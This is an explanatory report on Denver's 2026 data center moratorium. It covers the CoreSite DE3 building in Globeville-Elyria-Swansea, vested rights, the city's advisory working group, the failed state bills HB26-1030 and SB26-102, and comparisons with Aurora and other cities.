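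The moratorium does not cancel the site plan that Denver approved in March 2025, which covers the whole campus. Until the moratorium ends, CoreSite can't amend the plan or move on to the next permits. If the company keeps to its schedule, a pause that ends in 2027 won't delay construction. New limits on size, noise or distance from homes could affect DE4 and DE5 much more than the pause would.

### Why didn't the city stop DE3?

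City leaders told Denver7 that the moratorium leaves out DE3 because of how far construction had progressed and the approvals CoreSite already had. Both matter under the law of vested rights, which protects an owner's right to complete a project under the rules that applied when the government approved it.

Colorado has had a vested rights statute since 1987. A developer gains the right when a local government approves a detailed plan for a specific site after public notice and a hearing. The right normally lasts three years. During that time, the local government can't use its zoning powers to block or delay the project, with three exceptions:

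- the owner agrees
- a serious hazard emerges at or near the site that nobody could reasonably have discovered before the approval
- the government compensates the owner for what it has spent since the approval

The statute may not protect DE3, because Denver approved its site plan without a hearing. But Colorado courts also recognize vested rights under older legal principles, mainly when an owner has taken substantial steps relying on a valid building permit. CoreSite had permits and a building that was months from completion, so it would have had a strong case. Residents would have had trouble using DE3's pollution as grounds for revoking the permits, since anyone who knew the building needed diesel generators could have foreseen the exhaust.

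The lack of a hearing could hurt CoreSite's case for DE4 and DE5. If the 2025 approval doesn't count under the statute, the company would have to rely on the older principles, and it has no building permits for those two buildings. Even if the approval does count, its three years of protection from March 2025 would end in March 2028, well before CoreSite expects to start construction.

On May 4, the council extended the life of older site plans, which could keep CoreSite's valid until September 2030. The company's one good counterargument would be that a valid plan lets it build under the 2025 rules. City officials have consistently taken the opposite view, and the council could settle the matter by stating in the new ordinance that unbuilt phases of an approved campus must comply.

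### Can new rules bind DE3?

In February, the mayor's office said in a news release that existing and permitted projects "may be expected to follow new guidelines once announced", according to The Center Square's *Denver plans to block development of new data centers*. Watson was more definite in August, telling Denver7 that once Denver has new regulations, the CoreSite building "will be held accountable for any of those new regulations as well."

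Watson's statement is too broad. Cities can usually change the rules for how an existing business operates, but they rarely apply new rules about location to a building that was legal when it was built. Planners call such a building or its use "nonconforming". The owner can generally keep using it, though the city may restrict its expansion.

| Possible new rule | Could it apply to DE3? | Main reason |
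|---|---|---|
| Public reports on electricity and water use | Yes | CoreSite could comply without changing the building |
| Lower noise limits | Yes, perhaps after a grace period | Noise limits apply to what a business does each day |
| Fewer hours of generator testing | Probably | The state permit sets a maximum, and a city could set a lower one |
| Cleaner engines or exhaust controls | Possibly, with a long deadline | CoreSite could argue that the cost is unreasonable |
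| A limit on water use | Possibly | The cooling system needs a certain amount to run |
| Minimum distance from homes | Almost certainly not | CoreSite can't move the building |
| A public hearing before approval | No | The city has already approved it |

The new rules would apply to DE3 only if the council wrote them to cover existing data centers. Otherwise, DE3 would operate under the current rules indefinitely.

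Reporting requirements would be the easiest place to start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* proposes monthly reports on electricity and water use from every data center that consumes 10 MW or more, including those already operating or under construction. Nebraska adopted similar requirements in April 2026. DE3 might draw only about 10 MW at half load, so Denver would need to base the threshold on a building's capacity rather than its consumption to be sure of including it.

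Denver already regulates existing buildings through Energize Denver, a 2021 ordinance that requires owners of buildings of 25,000 square feet or more to report their energy use each year and meet efficiency targets. DE3 meets the size threshold. Residents have asked for records of its water use and how often its generators run, but annual energy figures would show little about either.

A new noise rule could also help the people across the street. Johnston said the city should ask whether someone next door could read at 9 p.m. or get a baby to sleep in the afternoon. The current ordinance's sound measurements heavily discount low frequencies. If the council added a separate limit for low-frequency noise, that limit could apply to DE3's cooling towers and generators without forcing CoreSite to rebuild, although the company might have to install barriers or quieter fans.

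Rules for the generators would be harder. Colorado generally allows cities to adopt stricter air pollution rules than the state's, so Denver could probably require cleaner exhaust. The vested rights statute makes an exception for ordinances that are general in nature, such as fire and electrical codes, so CoreSite would be more likely to challenge a rule that applied only to data centers. A rule for all large backup generators would be safer in court, but it would also cover hospitals, which would have to pay for new equipment or get an exemption.

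A requirement for cleaner engines would cost CoreSite least if it took effect before the company installed the remaining eight, which were not yet in place in June 2026. But Denver may not have new rules until the second half of 2027.

There is a good case for including DE3 in any water rule. A Denver Water spokesperson told Bhakta that the building's projected use was "far above the typical industrial user" and other data centers in the region. The utility estimated that DE3 could need roughly 20 times the 4.4 million gallons or so that an average industrial customer uses in a year. That estimate matches what DE3 would use if it ran at its expected peak all year. At the average rate CoreSite expects, it would still use nine or ten times as much as a typical industrial customer. Denver Water sets its own rules for customers, so it could act without waiting for a change in the zoning code.

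### Who is writing the rules?

The council left the details to a working group that will recommend rules on subjects including noise, air pollution, energy and zoning, according to Wilson's *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development* (2026). The ordinance also requires the group to consider water, Rocky Mountain Voice reports. By August, the group's task also included building codes, according to Govly's *Your Weekly Denver City Council Wrap-Up* (2026).

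The city is spending $400,000 on the process from its Climate Protection Fund, which is funded by a sales tax voters approved in 2020. The money pays two outside firms, Group 14 Engineering and Civic Consulting Collaborative, to run the meetings and public outreach. People could apply for seats on the advisory group from August 21 to September 4. The mayor and council announced the 26 members on October 7, according to *Denver names data center advisory group amid moratorium* (Booth and Lenz, 2026).

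In May, the council's plan divided the seats as follows.

| Interest | Seats |
|---|---|
| Community members | 7 |
| City departments | 7 |
| City council | 3 |
| Advocacy groups | 3 |
| Utilities | 2 |
| Labor unions | 2 |
| Industry | 1 |
| Subject expert | 1 |

These add up to 26, the size of the group the city eventually named, but the mix may have changed. In August, the city said the group would include air quality experts and people from academia and health care, who would be hard to fit into a single expert seat.

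Neither version set aside seats for GES. Community members only had to live in Denver, so the city could have filled all seven seats from other neighborhoods. The GES Coalition had submitted a list of people it wanted in the group, including environmental advocates and academics who understand data centers and utilities. It is unclear whether the city chose anyone from the list or how many members live in GES.

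### Is the process politicized?

Coalition organizer Alfonso Espino told Denver7 in August that the working group was "very politicized" because the mayor's office, council members and a few others would choose its members from the applicants. He said some neighbors suspected it was a "dog and pony show" meant to ease public pressure while officials did nothing about DE3 and ignored the group's recommendations.

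Mayor Johnston said the city could extend the moratorium, severely restrict new data centers or "decide to not build any more data centers at all". Johnston also said Denver didn't want to rush into a solution residents opposed.

Espino is right that elected officials control the process. They choose the members, and the council can reject the group's advice. That is normal for an advisory group, but the city could have made this one more independent by letting neighborhood organizations fill some seats themselves. Under the May plan, city departments and council members held ten seats, as many as community members and advocacy groups combined.

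In Mile High CRE's *City Council Enacts Moratorium on Data Center Development*, the coalition also warned that the year must not become a "lobbyist waiting room". The plan gave less support to this fear, because the industry was to have only one of the 26 seats. Including utilities and construction unions, which also have reasons to favor growth, would bring the total to five. Companies can still directly lobby the mayor and council, who will make the final decision.

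Mayor Johnston said every option is open, but the options he listed all concerned new data centers, which doesn't address the complaint about DE3. The working group would show most clearly that it had listened to Espino by making recommendations on noise, generator testing and public reporting for existing data centers.

### What happens when the year runs out?

In May, Government Technology reported that the council planned to convene the working group within weeks, but the city didn't name the members until October, almost five months into the 12-month pause. Espino called the delay "really shameful".

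The city planned meetings and small neighborhood gatherings through the rest of 2026 and into 2027. It had apparently published no recommendations by early December. According to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026), the group is supposed to finish by May, before the moratorium expires, and the council plans to take up the resulting policies that summer.

If the moratorium ended on May 21 and the council voted in July or August, developers could apply under the old code in between. The council could later apply its new rules to those applications, but that would invite the kind of dispute the moratorium was meant to prevent.

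An extension would close the gap, but the council needs to plan for one. The original bill took seven weeks to get from committee to a final vote. At that pace, an extension would have to leave committee around the end of March 2027, probably before the working group finishes. Denver also elects its mayor and council that spring, and the winners take office in July, so some of the people who vote on the final rules may have had no part in the moratorium or in officials' promises to GES.

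## Why did the state leave the matter to cities, and how does Denver compare with other places?

Colorado left data centers to its cities by default, because the legislature passed neither of two competing bills in 2026. One was meant to attract the industry and the other to restrict it, and both died in committee within four days of each other in May. Denver's council passed its moratorium a week later. The moratorium covers data centers of any size, which makes it stricter than some others in Colorado, but the building that prompted it was nearly finished. In Aurora, the large suburb to the east, a developer gave up its proposed site while the city still had no moratorium.

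### The bill to attract data centers

State Representative Alex Valdez, a Denver Democrat, introduced HB26-1030 in January. It would have exempted certified data centers from Colorado's 2.9 percent sales and use tax for 20 years, with a possible ten-year extension. An operator had to commit to investing $250 million within five years and breaking ground within two years of certification, according to the official summary (Colorado General Assembly, *Data Center & Utility Modernization*, 2026). The bill also set conditions on wages, energy efficiency and water. A new state authority could have made companies repay the tax if they broke their commitments.

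CoreSite broke ground on DE3 in 2025, probably too early for it to benefit, but DE4 and DE5 might have qualified. Under the same assumptions as the city tax estimates above, the construction materials and first set of computers for those two buildings would bring the state about $39 million in tax, more than four times the rebate CoreSite once sought from Denver. The city's sales tax would still have applied unless Denver waived it too.

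*Death of second data-center bill ends all talk of incentives or safeguards* (2026), from the state Chamber of Commerce's news site, TSS Colorado, reported that none of the ten data center companies headquartered in Colorado had an in-state project large enough to qualify. CoreSite looks like an exception, because DE3 alone was expected to cost more than $250 million.

Unions and the data center industry supported the bill. Sandra Hagen Solin, founder of a developers' coalition called the DataGrid Consortium, estimated that it would generate 82,212 job-years and $3.8 billion for workers through 2029, according to TSS Colorado's *Rewritten data-center incentive bill ready for first hearing; here are its details*. That is about $46,000 per job-year. The bill would have required roughly twice that pay for permanent data center jobs in metro Denver, so the estimate probably includes many lower-paid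 jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

Opponents of the bill objected to its cost. Kathy White of the Colorado Fiscal Institute, a budget research group, said in Earthjustice's *Colorado Advocates* that the state couldn't afford a tax break for some of the world's richest companies while it faced a shortfall of nearly $1 billion. AARP Colorado, which represents older residents, complained that the bill did not guarantee that electric rates would stay the same.

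In April, Valdez circulated a rewrite of the bill that would have made data centers above 50 MW pay for all the new power plants and lines they needed. Developers would also have paid fees, with 30 percent going to community benefits such as job training. Environmental groups still weren't satisfied, and on May 7 Valdez asked the House energy committee to kill the bill. It did so by 11 votes to 2, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1030* (2026). Valdez voted with the majority, so the count doesn't reliably show how many members opposed the idea.

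### The bill to restrict them

Senator Cathy Kipp and Representative Kyle Brown, both Democrats, sponsored SB26-102. Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Measures to Ensure Accountability for Large-Load Data Centers* (2026), the text of the bill, would have required operators of large data centers to:

- buy or generate enough new renewable electricity to match their annual use from 2031, with some of it matched hour by hour
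- pay for the power plants and lines they needed, through contracts of at least 15 years or money up front
- report their electricity use, water use and generator hours to the state each year, for publication
- use Tier 4 engines if they relied on diesel for backup

Cities would no longer have been able to treat a large data center as a use by right. In a disproportionately impacted community, the developer would also have had to pay a contractor chosen by the state health department to study cumulative impacts. Before applying for a permit, it would have had to present the results at three or more public hearings or comment periods, at least one of them in the neighborhood. The binding benefit agreement would have come next, after talks with at least three community organizations within two miles.

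Much of this resembles what GES residents had asked of CoreSite in February. Alfonso Espino testified for the bill on behalf of the GES Coalition at a nearly six-hour hearing on March 18, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-102* (2026). Harmony Cummings, AARP and most of the environmental groups that spoke also supported it. The electricians', pipefitters' and laborers' unions opposed it, along with the Data Center Coalition and several chambers of commerce. Boulder County supported the bill, Weld County opposed it, and the statewide association, Colorado Counties Inc., wanted amendments.

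### Why did both bills die?

Once Valdez's bill had failed, Kipp tried to combine the two approaches. The new draft kept the community protections and offered two 15-year tax exemptions a year, for which companies would compete on clean energy, job quality and community benefits. Kipp sent it out at about 10 p.m. on Sunday, May 10, three days before the session had to end, as Best (2026) reported in *Why Did the Data Center Bill Have to Die?*

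On Monday morning, Kipp thought the bill had enough votes, but then saw union representatives lobbying against it at the Capitol. The unions felt that environmental groups had shut them out of the negotiations. Kipp denied this and said the sponsors had held about a hundred meetings, some with labor. That afternoon, the committee postponed the bill indefinitely at Kipp's request. Colorado General Assembly records show a vote of 9 to 0.

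The bill faced obstacles besides the unions. Best found that some utilities thought hourly matching was physically impossible and that local governments saw the bill as an intrusion on their control of land use. Senator Byron Pelton, a Republican, said county commissioners had been texting all morning that the bill was "still not there yet".

The compromise failed that Monday because the draft came late, but two groups that the Democratic majority depends on had disagreed all session. Unions wanted construction work and thought Colorado needed tax breaks to get it. Environmental groups wanted limits on power use and pollution, and many of their supporters rejected any tax break. Each side could stop the other's bill, so no law passed. Senator Lisa Cutter, who chaired the committee, found it troubling that Colorado had ended up with neither tax breaks nor "guardrails", TSS Colorado reported.

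The state still has some control. The utilities commission decides what Xcel may charge data centers, and the air division issues permits for their generators. Either bill would have left zoning to local governments, though SB26-102 would have removed the option that Denver used for DE3.

### Would SB26-102 have covered DE3?

SB26-102 would not have covered DE3 by itself, but it probably would have covered CoreSite's full campus. The committee never adopted Kipp's rewrite, so the version from the start of the session is the only official text. The final cost analysis, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-102* (2026), is also based on that version.

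The bill applied to any new data center with a peak load above 30 MW. It also applied to groups of new data centers with a combined peak load above 60 MW if they had the same owner and were on the same site or adjoining sites. Peak load included all the power a building draws, including for cooling, so the full campus would have counted as 66 MW.

| | Peak load | Limit | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
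| DE3 alone | About 20 MW | 30 MW | No |
| All three buildings, if DE3 opened after the law took effect | 66 MW | 60 MW | Yes |
| DE4 and DE5, if DE3 opened before the law took effect | About 46 MW together | 60 MW together, 30 MW each | Probably not |

DE3's opening date matters because the bill counted only new data centers toward the 60 MW. The bill would have taken effect when the governor signed it, probably in May or June 2026, before DE3 was running, so all three buildings would have counted as new. If lawmakers pass the same definitions in 2027, DE3 may already be open, and the other two buildings would then fall below both limits unless one were much larger than the other. The bill's text doesn't make clear whether the state could avoid that result by treating the campus as one existing data center that was adding more than 30 MW. A new bill could settle the matter by counting all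 the power at a site, regardless of when each building opened.

The Colorado Sun pointed out that the bill would have required hearings and benefit agreements, neither of which CoreSite had to provide in Elyria-Swansea. Those requirements would not have applied to a lone 18 MW building, so residents would have gained leverage only when CoreSite applied to build the rest of the campus.

The biggest effect on DE3 might have come years later. The bill treated a group of buildings above 60 MW as a single large data center and required all the diesel generators there to meet Tier 4. Under a literal reading, DE3's Tier 2 engines would have become illegal once the campus passed 60 MW, though CoreSite would surely have disputed that reading. The bill was weaker on testing than the permit DE3 already has, allowing 50 hours a year instead of 25.

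### What is planned for 2027?

Kipp told the committee in May that next year's bill would include incentives. Wilson reported that, as of August, Kipp and Brown still intended to bring a bill but weren't sure what would be in it. They do not appear to have released a draft by early December.

Brown argued that the spread of local pauses shows the need for "some kind of floor from the state", since every moratorium eventually ends. A floor would set minimum rules that cities could make stricter. It would stop developers from playing one Colorado city against another, but they could still go to Wyoming.

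Governor Jared Polis, who wanted to attract data centers, will also leave office because of term limits. Phil Weiser, the Democratic nominee and the heavy favorite when Axios wrote about the race in August, opposed a statewide ban but favored public reporting of water and energy use and protection for utility customers. Those positions overlap with much of SB26-102, but they leave open whether a new law would include special provisions for neighborhoods like GES, the part of the bill that mattered most to the coalition.

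### Denver and other places in Colorado

Without a state law, Colorado's cities and counties have adopted very different rules. The table shows how several of them would apply to a new building of DE3's size.

| Place | Rule | Would it stop a new 18 MW building? |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | One-year pause, to May 21, 2027 | Yes |
| Aurora | Pause through September 2027 | Probably |
| Jefferson County | Pause, extended to March 2027 | Probably |
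| Broomfield | 18-month pause for data centers of 10 MW or more | Yes |
| Lochbuie | Five-year pause | Probably |
| Longmont | Cap of 100 MW, or 5 percent of the region's grid | No |
| Weld County | Data centers under 50 MW allowed in industrial areas | No |

Longmont's cap has an advantage over a pause because it doesn't expire. But it targets strain on the power grid, and a building far too small to strain the grid can still have 14 diesel engines across from an apartment building. Weld County's rule would suit CoreSite even better because it allows mid-sized data centers on industrial land, much as Denver's code did when staff approved DE3.

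Jefferson County, west of Denver, has a similar problem to Denver's. Its zoning policies don't clearly define a data center, and the closest definition is almost 50 years old. Commissioners had already paused applications, and they extended the pause the day after Denver's vote. Larimer County has also extended its pause, which suggests that Denver may need to extend its own beyond the first year.

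Aurora is the most useful comparison because residents there fought a project at a much earlier stage. The city already had a data center campus under construction near Denver's airport, planned for more than 177 MW, according to The Center Square's *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers*. That is about ten times DE3's capacity. Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban* reported that on August 10 the council voted 6–5 against a six-month pause, with the mayor breaking the tie, and chose to write standards without one.

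Attention then turned to Trident, Vantage Data Centers' proposed project near the Green Valley Ranch and Windler housing developments. By October 22, Vantage was looking for another site and had asked the city to delay both new rules and a moratorium (Harford, 2026, *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium*). Mayor Mike Coffman refused any delay and now supported an indefinite moratorium. The council again rejected a moratorium on October 26, and residents shouted "shame" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of ‘shame’*).

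Another attempt to pass the pause failed in early November, although a ban on tax incentives for data centers moved forward at the same time (Harford, 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*). The pause passed on November 23. "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with," Coffman said (Harford, 2026, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*).

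Vantage had started looking elsewhere a month before Aurora had any moratorium. Public pressure was enough because the company had not gone beyond a proposal. CoreSite already had a site plan, permits and most of a building by the time nearly 700 people came to the February town hall. Officials may also take complaints from newer housing developments more seriously than those from GES, but the difference in timing alone could explain the different outcomes.

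Aurora's moratorium, like Denver's, does not stop every data center project. Microsoft is going ahead with one there, Harford (2026) reported in *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations*.

### Denver and the rest of the country

Denver was fairly early but not unusual. Scripps News reported in October that nearly 500 communities had a pause or ban, a little over 1 percent of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships. Most of the others have probably never had a large data center proposal. The figure is a good sign of how far the opposition has spread, but a poor measure of how much construction has stopped, because it counts a village's short pause the same as a big city's ban.

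States have mostly moved more slowly. In August, New York was the only state with a broad moratorium, while 38 offered tax incentives. But legislators in at least 28 of those states considered bills this year to reduce the incentives, according to Westword's *Both Colorado Data Center Bills Rejected in Final Days* (2026).

Cleveland's pause is narrower than Denver's. The city council paused only "standalone, principal-use" data centers, for three months from July with a possible extension of up to three more, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). Denver's ordinance leaves it unclear whether a company could fill several floors of an office tower with servers, but the word "standalone" in Cleveland's pause seems to allow it. Cleveland's short deadline puts more pressure on officials to finish but leaves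 residents little time to take part.

Mattoon, a small city in Illinois, used floor area instead. Its moratorium applies to data centers larger than 21,780 square feet, or half an acre (City of Mattoon, *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). DE3 is almost eight times that size. Floor area is easy to check on a building plan, but buildings of the same size can differ greatly in power use and the number of generators they need.

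Other cities' timelines suggest how long it takes to write data center rules. Aurora, Illinois, paused applications for 180 days and adopted detailed rules in March 2026, according to the city's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* (2026). Denver took 139 days just to name its working group. Charlotte, North Carolina, is closer to Denver's pace. It began a pause on June 8 and voted in October to extend it to as late as October 18, 2027, according to the City of Charlotte.

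### The arguments for and against a pause

Supporters of a pause argue that a city needs rules before projects arrive, according to States Newsroom's *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows* (2026). At DE3, for example, even council members who regretted the approval could do little once CoreSite had its permits. Writing rules without a pause also gives developers a reason to apply before the new rules take effect.

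But Brown's question about moratoriums, "then what do we do afterward?", is also the right test for Denver's. The moratorium doesn't limit noise or reduce exhaust, and it doesn't affect data centers that are already running. If Denver's working group produces weak rules, or the council never votes on them, the year will only have delayed the next data center like DE3.

The industry mainly objects that pauses drive away investment, and some union members agree. When Lansing, Michigan, passed a 182-day pause in July, a representative of the local pipe trades union said it could hurt the city's economy, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).

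Proof of such losses in Colorado is hard to find. The state had few very large data centers before any of these pauses began, which the industry blamed on the lack of tax breaks. Industry representatives called those breaks a prerequisite for major investment in hyperscale facilities, but large projects have come to Aurora without a state exemption. Colorado would probably attract more of them if it offered one. A one-year pause in Denver is a much smaller deterrent than the lack of an exemption, particularly for CoreSite, whose next building was already years away.

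### Do pauses push data centers onto weaker communities?

Seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data center near them, while 53 percent would oppose a nuclear plant, according to a March Gallup poll cited by States Newsroom. If most places object, developers have an incentive to look for places that can't object effectively. A town with a small planning staff and a tight budget may find it harder to turn down the tax revenue or negotiate good terms.

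There is some evidence that projects move elsewhere. Vantage looked for a new site after Aurora residents objected to the first. Cheyenne, Wyoming, decided against a moratorium about a week after Denver passed one, and Valdez and the unions both said Wyoming would gain from Colorado's restrictions. But Cheyenne decided after a long public hearing, so its residents had a say. TSS Colorado attributed Wyoming's advantage to the state's encouragement of developers, which would exist with or without a pause in Denver.

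Small communities can also refuse data centers, even without a big city's resources. Lochbuie has the longest moratorium in Colorado, and rural Huron County, Michigan, adopted a three-year one.

None of this shows whether displaced projects end up in poorer or more polluted places than the ones that turned them away. To find out, researchers would have to trace projects that developers withdrew after local opposition to where they were eventually built, then compare the people living near both sites. They would also need to account for land prices and power lines, which influence where a company builds even when nobody objects.

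A data center like DE3 is more likely to be displaced within metro Denver than beyond it, because CoreSite's customers want their servers nearby. The next one could go to a suburb that still allows mid-sized data centers by right. Data centers could also shift between Denver neighborhoods if the city's new rules only add a public hearing, since residents with flexible jobs, fluent English and money for a lawyer are better placed to win one. SB26-102 was meant to counter that advantage by requiring more of developers in disproportionately impacted communities than elsewhere. Denver could do the same in its own code without waiting for the legislature.
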